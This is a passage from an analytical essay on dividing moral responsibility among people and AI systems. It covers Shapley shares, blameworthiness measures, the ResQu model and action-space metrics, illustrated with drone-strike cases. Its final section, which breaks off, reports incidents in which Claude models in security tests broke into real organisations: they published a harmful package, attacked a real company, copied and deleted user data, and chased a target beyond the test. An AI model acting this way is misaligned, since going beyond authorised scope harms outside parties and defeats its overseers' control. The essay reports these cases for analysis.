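Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that above a certain level of machine autonomy, which they call the Accountability Horizon, no assignment of responsibility to individuals can be legitimate. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares among the people and AI systems involved, and propose four axioms:

1. **Attributability:** a party has a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
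2. **Foreseeability bound:** a party's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given what the party did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops between people and AI systems. For example, a physician reviews an AI system's treatment advice and sends new information back to a diagnostic system, which influences the next advice. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the system acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score of any AI system in such loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop.

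The proof has three steps. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so Axiom 1 gives everyone else a share of zero. No member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, so Axiom 2 limits each share to that amount. The shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), but Axiom 4 requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility is assigned to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that a hypothetical hospital system with a Λ of 0.175 is well below the threshold, while a trading system with a Λ of 0.621 is just below it.

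Neither of the drone cases contains a loop, because the drone sends nothing back to the people who launched it. The one-operator case is a counterexample to Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate assignment always exists whenever there is no loop. The commander knew of a 2% risk, so Axiom 2 limits the commander's share to 0.02. If the drone's information implied a 3% chance that the soldiers were surrendering, its share is at most 0.03. The two shares then add up to at most 0.05, but Axiom 4 requires them to add up to 1.

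The mistake is in the paper's proof that legitimate assignments exist below the threshold. The proof assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1 and cites the NESS test as the reason. But that test identifies causes and doesn't determine how likely anyone should have thought the outcome was.

Axiom 2 is the least plausible of the four. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The killer could foresee only a 1/6 chance of death, so Axiom 2 limits his share of responsibility to 1/6. Axiom 4 then requires somebody else to have the other 5/6. This is absurd, and the case involves neither AI nor a loop. Foresight can be a condition for responsibility, and the size of a foreseen risk affects how reckless an action was, but neither fact makes probability an upper limit on responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga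 appeal to the idea in tort law that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability concerns who caused a harm that has already happened, not how likely the harm was beforehand.

Axiom 1 has the same problem as the but-for test. If both operators in the two-launcher case were certain to launch, neither launch changed the probability of the deaths, so each operator's share is zero. Tibebu and Shemtaga again cite the NESS test in support, although both launches are causes under that test.

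Axiom 4 treats responsibility as a fixed total, but two people who together push a third off a cliff can each be fully responsible for the death. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it by mentioning that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, but those liabilities add up to more than 1. The axiom also requires someone to be responsible for every type of outcome, including pure accidents. And because AI systems can have shares of responsibility, an assignment could satisfy all the axioms without making any person responsible. Axiom 3 is more reasonable, but the contradiction doesn't depend on it.

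The step from autonomy to foresight is doubtful as well. A trader may have no idea what an AI agent will do next and still know that almost anything it does will lose money. The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. This would make responsibility easier to assign when more parties are involved, whereas the problem of many hands would lead us to expect the opposite.

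Tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems matched the theorem exactly, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency. So I would not use the threshold to decide whether anyone can be responsible for a real system. The theorem shows that its axioms conflict, but they conflict even for an ordinary killing, as in the revolver case. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if Axiom 1 requires only that the group as a whole contributed to the outcome. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead, possibly using Shapley values.

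## How is responsibility divided into shares, and who takes the machine's share?

Once we know which groups could have prevented a harm, we still have to work out how much responsibility each member has. A common way to divide it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. In the two-launcher case, each operator gets 1/6 of the responsibility and the drone gets 2/3. If the drone cannot be morally responsible, we need a separate way to decide what to do with its share.

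### Averaging over orderings

Suppose the players join a group one at a time, and each gets whatever their arrival adds to the group's worth. This depends on the order in which they arrive, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, propose three axioms for dividing blame:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the worth of the whole group.
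- **Symmetry:** renaming the players does not change anyone's share.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if a player adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, the player's share is at least as large in the first.

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) characterises it by a different set of axioms, including one that gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group.

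*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* sets a group's worth at 1 if it could have prevented the harm, and at 0 otherwise. In each order, the whole 1 goes to the player whose arrival makes prevention possible. In the two-launcher case, prevention takes either the drone or both operators:

| Order of arrival | Who makes prevention possible |
|---|---|
| drone, operator 1, operator 2 | drone |
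| drone, operator 2, operator 1 | drone |
| operator 1, drone, operator 2 | drone |
| operator 2, drone, operator 1 | drone |
| operator 1, operator 2, drone | operator 2 |
| operator 2, operator 1, drone | operator 1 |

The drone is decisive in four of the six orders, and each operator in one.

With many players it is quicker to go through the groups. If there are *n* players, the *s* members of a particular group are exactly the ones who arrive before player *i* in *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! of the *n*! orders. Player *i*'s share is therefore the sum, over all groups that do not contain *i*, of

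*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! × (worth of the group with *i* − worth of the group without *i*)

Operator 1 changes the worth of only one group, the one that consists of operator 2 alone, so operator 1's share is 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6.

### The same conduct, different shares

If the drone's error is a chance move, the drone is not a player and gets no share. The shares are then quite different:

| Case | Drone as a player | Drone's error as a chance move |
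|---|---|---|
| One-operator | commander 1/2, drone 1/2 | commander 1 |
| Two-launcher | each operator 1/6, drone 2/3 | each operator 1/2 |
| Both orders needed to launch | each operator 1/3, drone 1/3 | each operator 1/2 |

In the two-launcher case, an operator's share rises from 1/6 to 1/2 when the modeller stops counting the drone as a player, although nobody has acted differently. Baier, Funke and Majumdar warn against comparing shares across models, since a share only ranks a player against the others in the same game. An operator therefore cannot cite the 1/6 as proof of being only slightly responsible. But an inquiry would have to choose some model, and the operators would benefit from one that counts the drone as a player.

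The shares also depend on how many components we divide the machine into. Suppose we model the drone as two components, one that classifies targets and one that releases bombs, and either could have stopped the strike. Each component then gets 5/12 of the responsibility and each operator gets 1/12. Similarly, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the user as less of a cause after reading about an AI system in two parts.

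Shares can also fail to reflect what people did. Suppose only operator 1 launched. If shares depend on which groups had a strategy that ruled out the harm, operator 2 still gets 1/6, the same as operator 1. Similarly, in a secret ballot, every voter gets an equal share of responsibility for a candidate's defeat, including those who voted for the candidate. The causal notion of responsibility avoids this by holding other people's choices fixed. In the operators' case, it gives operator 1 and the drone 1/2 each, and operator 2 nothing.

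The shares also don't distinguish between the power to cause a harm and the power to prevent it. In one of Baier, Funke and Majumdar's examples, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 3 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, as in the two-launcher case. But guard 3 can kill the prisoner by himself and cannot save him by himself, while the drone can spare the soldiers by itself but can kill them only if someone launches it.

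### Who takes the share that the drone cannot bear?

We could leave the drone's 2/3 unassigned and treat it as the size of the responsibility gap, in the spirit of Da Silva's definition. But the size would then depend on how we model the drone. It would be 5/6 if we described the drone as two components, and zero if we treated its error as a chance move.

We could also scale up the human shares to add up to 1. Each operator would then have 1/2, and the commander in the one-operator case would have sole responsibility. But it is unclear why people should be more responsible for a strike just because their weapon cannot be responsible. The best answer is probably that they chose to use such a weapon, but then we should assess that choice directly.

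A third option is to add the people who made the drone dangerous as players. Suppose the drone's error is a chance move, but the engineers could have kept the drone out of service. The engineers can then prevent the harm alone, as the drone could when it was a player, so they get 2/3 and each operator gets 1/6. If they could only have reduced the error rate from 2% to 1%, we can value each group by how much it could have lowered the risk. The engineers and the two operators then get 1/3 each. This seems the best of the three options because it gives people shares for their own choices. The engineers' share depends on what they could have done, so nobody simply inherits the drone's share.

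The law sometimes makes one party cover another's share. Napel and Welter (2022) explain in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* that the victims of a cartel can make any one member compensate them on behalf of all. EU law then requires the other members to reimburse that firm in proportion to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", which Napel and Welter propose to measure with the Shapley value. This works because firms have money to reimburse each other. An operator who paid the drone's share would need a claim against the drone's owner or an insurer, since the drone has no money.

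Compensation is also easier to transfer than blame. An insurer can pay for a crash without having done anything wrong. Friedenberg and Halpern think that when the law makes one party pay for everyone, it considers more than how blameworthy each party is.

A legislature could decide that machines bear no liability. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) similarly assumes that parties that suffer losses but cause none bear no liability, then calculates weights that coincide with a Shapley value. The axioms do not help with the earlier decision about who can bear a share.

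### Blame that belongs to a group

The calculations with worths of 0 and 1 ignore how likely the harm was and what it would have cost to avoid it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take both into account. They compare what someone did with each alternative, and define the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative as

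δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm, and *c* is its extra cost, or zero if it would have cost less. *N* is a number greater than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* makes a given cost less of an excuse. The person's overall degree is the highest degree for any alternative. For example, if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1 but *c* may be close to *N*, in which case Bob is hardly to blame for Tom's death.

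The commander in the one-operator case has a degree of 0.02 if keeping the drone on the ground would have cost nothing, and 0.015 if it would have left a village undefended, at a cost of *N*/4.

As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the probabilities do not have to be the person's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. A commander who launches the drone hoping it will kill prisoners can be just as blameworthy as one who regrets the risk, but only the first intends the deaths.

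The measure gives odd results when many people contribute to a harm. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Since none of them could have made much difference, each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, even though the group is clearly to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had suggested treating the fishermen in a similar example as a single agent, whose degree of blameworthiness would be close to 1. They left open how to divide this blame among the members.

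Friedenberg and Halpern fill this gap in two steps. They first apply the same formula to groups. For a group, δ compares the actual probability of harm with the probability the group could have achieved by coordinating, and *c* includes the cost of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, for example, *c* may be so high that even the group bears little blame. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

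Suppose an observer is certain that both operators in the two-launcher case will launch. If the drone's error is a chance move, the degrees are as follows:

| | No costs | Coordination costs *N*/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either operator alone | 0 | 0 |
| The pair | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Each operator's share | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The share of 0.01 equals Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for an operator who was certain that the other operator would launch. In the second column, operators are less to blame when the procedure makes it hard for them to talk to each other. That is fair to the operators, but the model assigns no blame to whoever designed the procedure unless it includes them.

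People can also share the blame for a group's decision even if they voted against it. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a seven-member committee needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. One of the five thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any *n* members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points, at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Given her beliefs, the committee's degree of blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, hers would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a degree of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. Likewise, an operator who holds back may deserve some blame for not trying to stop the other operator.

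*From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) asks how much blame each member bears when we hold a group responsible. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that there is not always an answer. A stew may be delicious because of how its ingredients combine, without any ingredient accounting for a particular fraction of the taste. If Cooper is right, we should reject the efficiency axiom, because some of the group's blame belongs to no individual. A supporter of Shapley shares could reply that we often have to divide compensation anyway. This is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not show that the rule measures how much each person is to blame.

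### Blame over a series of decisions

Someone who supervises a drone for several hours makes many decisions, and so does the drone. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study how to divide blame in cases like this. They measure the blame to be divided as the difference between a team's average performance and the performance it could have achieved. They argue that an agent should not get more blame for changing its behavior in a way that improves the team's performance while everyone else behaves as before.

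The Shapley value fails this requirement. In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid, and a second agent uses a model of the first to decide when to override its moves, which carries a penalty. The team does best when that model is accurate, but the Shapley value assigns the second agent the least blame when the model is inaccurate. A person who supervised a drone could similarly get less blame because they misjudged it.

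Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet their requirement and also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the rule that agents who add nothing get no blame. They compare several alternatives, two of which give these results for the drone:

- **The Banzhaf index** gives every group equal weight instead of averaging over orders. With the drone as a player in the two-launcher case, the drone gets 3/4 and each operator gets 1/4. The total is 5/4, so the method assigns more blame than there is.
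- **Average participation** takes the improvement that each group could have made, divides it equally among the members who matter, and averages over all groups. It meets a weaker version of the requirement. With the drone's error as a chance move, each operator gets 1/6 and nobody gets the other 2/3, although both players are human.

Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. They also argue that when investigators are unsure how the agents behaved, no agent should get more blame than it would if the investigators knew everything. They base this on the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By the same reasoning, if tests show only that a drone's error rate is between 1% and 3%, we should calculate the operators' blame using 1%.

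Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, people can lower their degree of responsibility by misbehaving more often. Suppose the commander sends the launch order twice, over separate channels. Each order has a degree of only 1/2, because the other would have launched the drone anyway. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proposes methods that remove this flaw. Shapley shares also avoid it if the players are people rather than single actions.

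Some of an action's effect may not pass through anyone's later decisions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulate a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient with sepsis. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at one step. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and Shapley values divide that part between them. The other 54% comes from changes in the patient's condition, so using Shapley values doesn't require attributing the whole effect to the agents. This method is meant to explain outcomes, whereas *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) uses Shapley values to train teams of language models.

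### Agents that try to avoid responsibility

Mu and Najib divide only the avoidable part of a risk, which is 88 percentage points for their two self-driving cars on a snowy road. They set a group's worth at the probability of a crash if its members do what they actually did and everyone else tries to prevent it:

| Cars that behave as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12% |
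| First car only | 60% |
| Second car only | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

The first car adds 48 percentage points if it joins the group first and 80 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car adds 8 or 40, so its share is 0.24.

Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the probability, that parties with equal contributions get equal shares, and that a party that contributes nothing gets nothing. They also state that a party's share for a broader outcome, if that outcome is avoidable, is never smaller than its share for a narrower one, and that its share for "A or B" is never greater than the sum of its shares for A and for B.

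The two operators' launches show that both of these results are false. Operator 1 has a share of 1/2 for the outcome "both operators launched", but no share for the broader outcome "operator 2 launched", which disproves the first result. The second fails for the outcome "at least one operator launched", which means that either operator 2 launched or only operator 1 did. Operator 1's share is 1/2 for the whole outcome but 0 for each part. These shares are reasonable, so the problem is in the proofs, not the definition. The proofs assume that a player's share cannot fall when the worth of every group rises or stays the same, but a player's Shapley value can fall in that case.

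Mu and Najib then consider agents that weigh responsibility against reward. Each agent tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × share of responsibility

where λ is how much the agent cares about responsibility. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. They give a method for computing one that needs an amount of memory at most polynomial in the size of the game.

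Agents like this may still do harm together. Suppose launching the drone adds 1.5 to each operator's payoff, and λ is 100. An operator who launches alone has a share of 0.02, which subtracts 2, so launching is not worthwhile. If both launch, each has a share of 0.01, which subtracts only 1. There are therefore two equilibria without randomising, one where both hold back and one where both launch. If ten operators could each launch the drone and all did, each would lose only 0.2. Assigning the full 0.02 to every operator who launches would remove this incentive, but the shares would no longer add up to the risk.

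### Does the method blame the most capable?

The first car gets more than twice as much responsibility as the second because it is more likely to stop when it brakes. It may seem unfair to blame whoever could contribute most to safety the most, and doing so could discourage people from acquiring the power to prevent harm. For example, we can add to the one-operator case a supervisor who has an abort switch and does not use it. If the drone's error is a chance move, the supervisor and the commander get 1/2 each, so anyone offered the supervisor's job would have a reason to ask for a drone without a switch.

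A supporter of the method can reply that ability increases a party's share only if the party fails to use it. If the first car had braked and the second had not, the first car's share would have been 0 and the second's 0.08. We can also start the game earlier, so that it includes the supervisor's choice to refuse the switch. Someone who could have accepted the switch and used it does not escape responsibility by refusing it. If using an ability is a burden, as it may be for someone who watches 50 drones at once, Friedenberg and Halpern's formula reduces the blame.

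These replies do not help with the simulation in which an agent got more blame for acting on a more accurate model. For that case, we have to either give up one of the axioms or treat the shares as measuring how much each party has to explain rather than how much blame it deserves. It is reasonable to ask for the most explanation from those who had the most power to prevent a harm, even if their explanation turns out to be a good one.

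The objection is harder to answer when the machine is the most capable party. The case for treating a drone as a player is stronger if it can recognise surrender, but doing so reduces each operator's share from 1/2 to 1/6. An armed force could then lower its operators' responsibility by buying a more capable drone. To avoid this, we should treat the drone's error as a chance move when calculating the human shares, and include the people who built and bought the drone as players.

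## How much of an outcome is due to the person working with the machine?

An armed force could keep a person involved by having the drone show each column to an operator, who approves or rejects the strike. If the operator approves a wrongful strike, the operator is responsible under most of the accounts above, because a rejection would have saved the soldiers. That seems harsh if the drone is much better than the operator at recognising surrender and the operator had good reason to trust it. Several researchers have tried to measure how much people contribute to the outcome in such cases.

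### What the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's causal responsibility by how uncertain the outcome remains once we know what the machine observed, concluded and recommended. Their formula is

human share = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. Its entropy, H(Z), measures how uncertain that action is, and equals the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible actions, where *p* is each action's probability. H(Z | machine) is the average entropy that remains once we know the machine's part.

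Suppose the drone recommends striking half the time and holding fire the other half. If the operator always follows the advice, the two actions are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. Nothing remains uncertain once we know the advice, so the operator scores 0. If the operator departs from the advice 10% of the time, in either direction, H(Z) is still 1, but the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

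The operator therefore scores about 0.47, which is high for someone who changes one decision in ten. An operator who ignores the advice and decides by tossing a coin scores 1.

The formula measures how well we can predict the outcome from the machine, which is not quite the same as how much the person matters. An operator who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, despite reversing every decision. One who never looks at the advice but always judges correctly scores 0.47 if the machine is right 90% of the time. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the person's unique contribution. That explains the 0.47, because the machine could have supplied most of those correct decisions, but it doesn't explain the 0. They mostly apply the formula to rational operators, who would not reverse good advice.

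In the one-operator case, the drone chooses its target alone, so the commander scores 0 for that choice. To include the launch, we can define the outcome as whether a wrongful strike occurs on a given day. Suppose the commander launches the drone on a random half of days and a wrongful strike occurs on 1% of days. The outcome then has an entropy of 0.081 bits. Knowing whether the drone would err that day reduces this to 0.02 bits, and the commander's score is the share that remains, about 0.25. But a commander who launches the drone every day scores 0, because the outcome then varies only with the drone's errors. In the two-launcher case, an operator whose colleague always launches also scores 0 if we treat the colleague's order as known too. A score of 0 therefore does not show that the person bears no responsibility.

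Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that classifies possible targets and leaves the final decision to an operator with separate evidence. They measure each party's ability by its detection sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between its average readings for targets and for everything else. When the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. In their model the share is the same whether the operator must approve each strike or can only veto it, because the decision uses the same information either way. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop may give someone the blame without giving them much influence.

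### What people did and what they felt

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students in one experiment and 30 in another. The students used the height of a rectangle to judge whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. One machine was right 69% of the time and another 87%. The second experiment added a machine that detected nearly every defect but also rejected 65% of the good items. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), 60 students worked in pairs, with one doing the task and the other watching.

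The theoretical share in the table is the score of someone who combines all the evidence as well as possible. The measured share comes from the students' actual choices, and the felt share is their own rating from 1 to 7.

| Year | Student's ability | Machine | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | low | less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2019 | low | accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
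| 2019 | high | less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2019 | high | accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2019, second experiment | low | accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2019, second experiment | low | overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
| 2022 | low | less accurate | 69% | 81% | 4.5 |
| 2022 | low | accurate | 12% | 49% | 2.5 |

Across the six conditions from 2019, the theoretical averages correlate with the measured ones at 0.98, and the measured averages correlate with the felt ones at 0.94. The model therefore predicts well when people will contribute more or less. It predicts the amount badly for weak students with an accurate machine, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. In the first experiment, these students and the machine together had a detection sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so the students would have done better to follow the light and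 ignore the rectangle.

A higher human share can mean that the person is making the outcome worse. An armed force could raise its operators' share by telling them to disagree with the drone more often, but more soldiers might die as a result.

In the 2022 experiment, the machine's accuracy had less effect on the ratings given by the students who watched. They rated their partner's responsibility at 4.2 with the less accurate machine and 3.1 with the more accurate one. Douer and Meyer infer that managers may blame people for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust the machine.

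### The operator who scored zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real job with a responsibility score of exactly 0. The control room of an Israeli cheese factory monitors 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and a full container appears to be empty, but 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to inspect an empty one costs about 750 in lost production. The best operator therefore presses the button after every alert, even when they suspect a false alarm, and so contributes nothing of their own to the outcome.

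Douer and colleagues asked five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation.

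The supervisor had a point, though, because the operator could have called to ask about the container. In the story, the supervisor on duty had filled it only half an hour earlier, and a container usually lasts four hours. At the costs above, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance that the container is full exceeds about 13%, and the call might well have raised it above that. The score is 0 partly because the model includes only two options for the operator, flushing the container or climbing up to look.

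We also can't tell from the score whether the job is badly designed. Inspecting a container after every alert would cost almost 3 million shekels a month to save about 5,000, so it is sensible for the operator to obey. But counting the operator as a safeguard would be a mistake. A second sensor, or an automatic check against the time of the last filling, would probably save more milk than a more suspicious operator. The same score would be much more worrying for someone who approves drone strikes, because armed forces cite that person's approval as the reason the weapon is under control.

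These scores are averages and don't apply to a single past event. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures: the person's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the decision was given that information. In the paper's example, a machine classifies something as a signal. The probability of a signal is 72% given the machine's classification alone, 1% given only what the person saw, and 8% given both. The person decides that it is not a signal, which turns out to be wrong. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's own, so the person supplied 79% of the information. But the decision was fully reasonable, since it would be right 92% of the time.

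This is an improvement because it separates how much someone contributed from whether they did anything wrong. The commander in the one-operator case still contributes nothing to the drone's choice of target, but we could ask whether the launch was reasonable.

### Errors that a person would have made too

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, study systems in which an AI decides when it is confident and otherwise asks a person. They compare each error with what would have happened if the person had made every decision. An error is inevitable if the person would have got it wrong too, and avoidable otherwise. They also call an error flagged if the AI asked for help.

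They tested this on chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor.

| Error | Who is responsible | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | the doctor | 2 |
| Inevitable, unflagged | the AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Avoidable | the AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

Qi and colleagues concede that the second row may seem counterintuitive, because the patient would have got the wrong diagnosis even if the AI had asked. They reply that they are holding the AI to a standard under which it should always consider whether a person could help, rather than measuring the actual effect of asking.

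When the doctor would also have been wrong, we need no special standard to say that the AI's diagnosis caused the error. The doctor's mistake was a backup that never came into play, like Black in Frankfurt's example. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the failure to ask the doctor. The doctor would have corrected 73 of the 156 unflagged errors, or 47%. If nobody could tell in advance which ones, each failure to ask gave up the same chance of a correction, and it is reasonable to criticise the designer for the rule that kept the doctor from being asked. But the rule made a difference to only 73 diagnoses, so we should not count the other 83 errors as harm it caused.

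The criticism would also fail if earlier tests had shown that doctors read such images no better than the AI. Asking a doctor would then have been pointless, and the people to question would be those who used the system on images that neither doctors nor the AI could read.

The definitions handle one important kind of error badly. Suppose the AI asks for help but also shows the doctor its own wrong answer, and the doctor, who would have been right alone, accepts it. Under the definitions, this error is avoidable, so the doctor has no responsibility despite making the final decision. In their conclusion, Qi and colleagues instead divide avoidable errors into flagged and unflagged and allow that the doctor may be responsible for some of them, which seems better. The X-ray study does not test this, because in all 73 avoidable cases the AI had failed to ask for help.

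Qi and colleagues also adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness to the choice between introducing such a system and leaving every decision to people. With the X-rays, a standard accuracy score called F1 fell from 0.896 to 0.831 when the AI took over the cases it was confident about, and they treat the drop as the degree of blame. In their other study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. Agreement between the resulting grades and the original ones was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and they subtract this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. That number is hard to accept, because they treat the original human grades as free of error, so any disagreement counts against the AI, and because a measure of agreement is not a probability of harm.

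The doctor was responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors with the X-rays. This leaves no gap in responsibility, because the scheme also assigns some to the designer. The low number is weak evidence of how good the doctor was, since it would be low for any doctor whom the AI rarely consulted.

In the one-operator case, the drone could not ask anyone after its link failed, so the strike is an unflagged error. The drone and whoever allowed it to attack without asking are responsible, whether or not a person would have recognised the surrender. The same is true in the two-launcher case. The people who launched the drone matter only for the broader question of whether to use it. If human pilots would wrongly attack on 1% of patrols, using a drone that errs on 2% adds one percentage point of risk. If pilots would err on 3%, nobody is to blame for using the drone. This will not satisfy anyone who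 shares Sparrow's view that the dead are owed a responsible person.

### Taking away other people's options

Robots and people who share a space can also affect each other without anyone giving advice or orders. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced a measure of how far one agent on a grid limits the safe moves of another. It compares what the first agent did with what people would normally expect it to do:

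(B's safe moves if A had acted as expected − B's actual safe moves) / B's safe moves if A had acted as expected

If a pedestrian would have had ten safe moves and a robot leaves eight, the robot scores 0.2. The score is negative if the robot leaves more safe moves than expected. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), which extends the measure beyond grids, calls agents with positive scores assertive and those with negative scores courteous.

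The original measure has trouble with overdetermination. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If only one of them had stayed put, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores 0. But the blocked pedestrian would have had two more safe moves if both had stayed put.

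George and colleagues use the term "causal responsibility gap" for cases where a group is causally responsible but none of its members is on their own. They close the gap by applying the formula to groups. To avoid including bystanders, an algorithm starts with single agents, then tries larger groups, adding a group only if it limits the person's options further. The robot limits three of the seven pedestrians according to the individual scores, and all seven according to the group scores. In simulations with eight agents, such group effects were most common when the agents crossed a junction aggressively, and faded with distance.

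The two operators are in the same position as the robot and the pedestrian. If we take the drone's decision to strike as given and the strike leaves the soldiers no safe move, each operator scores 0, but the pair together scores 1, and so does the drone. In the one-operator case, the commander and the drone each score 1. A causal responsibility gap is much easier to close than the gap that worries Matthias and Sparrow, because George and colleagues deliberately leave out knowledge, intention and wrongdoing.

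The scores also depend on what we expect people to do. George and colleagues assume that everyone would normally stay put. But if the operators had standing orders to launch the drone every morning, launching would be expected, and even the pair would score 0. That score would show only that the operators had followed a routine, and we would have to ask who set the routine.

Each agent also has a score for the share of its own safe moves that the other agents left open. A warehouse worker boxed in by robots scores 0 and is not causally responsible for the collision that follows. In this case, the low score is a sign of a badly designed workplace. Where group effects are common, George and colleagues suggest changes such as barriers, separate lanes and traffic signals.

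## Can the decisive component be identified in real systems?

In the drone cases, we know what would have happened if the commander had held back, because we made the cases up. After a real accident, investigators have to find out. AI agents make this easier in one respect, because software can record everything an agent does. Investigators can then restart the agent from a chosen step, change one thing, and see whether it does the same again. Anthropic did this in 2026, after several of its Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

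### Four break-ins

The break-ins happened during security tests built by another company, Irregular. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. A later assessment by Anthropic describes four incidents:

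- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to complete its task against the fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and in at least one it copied user data and deleted an account.
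- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
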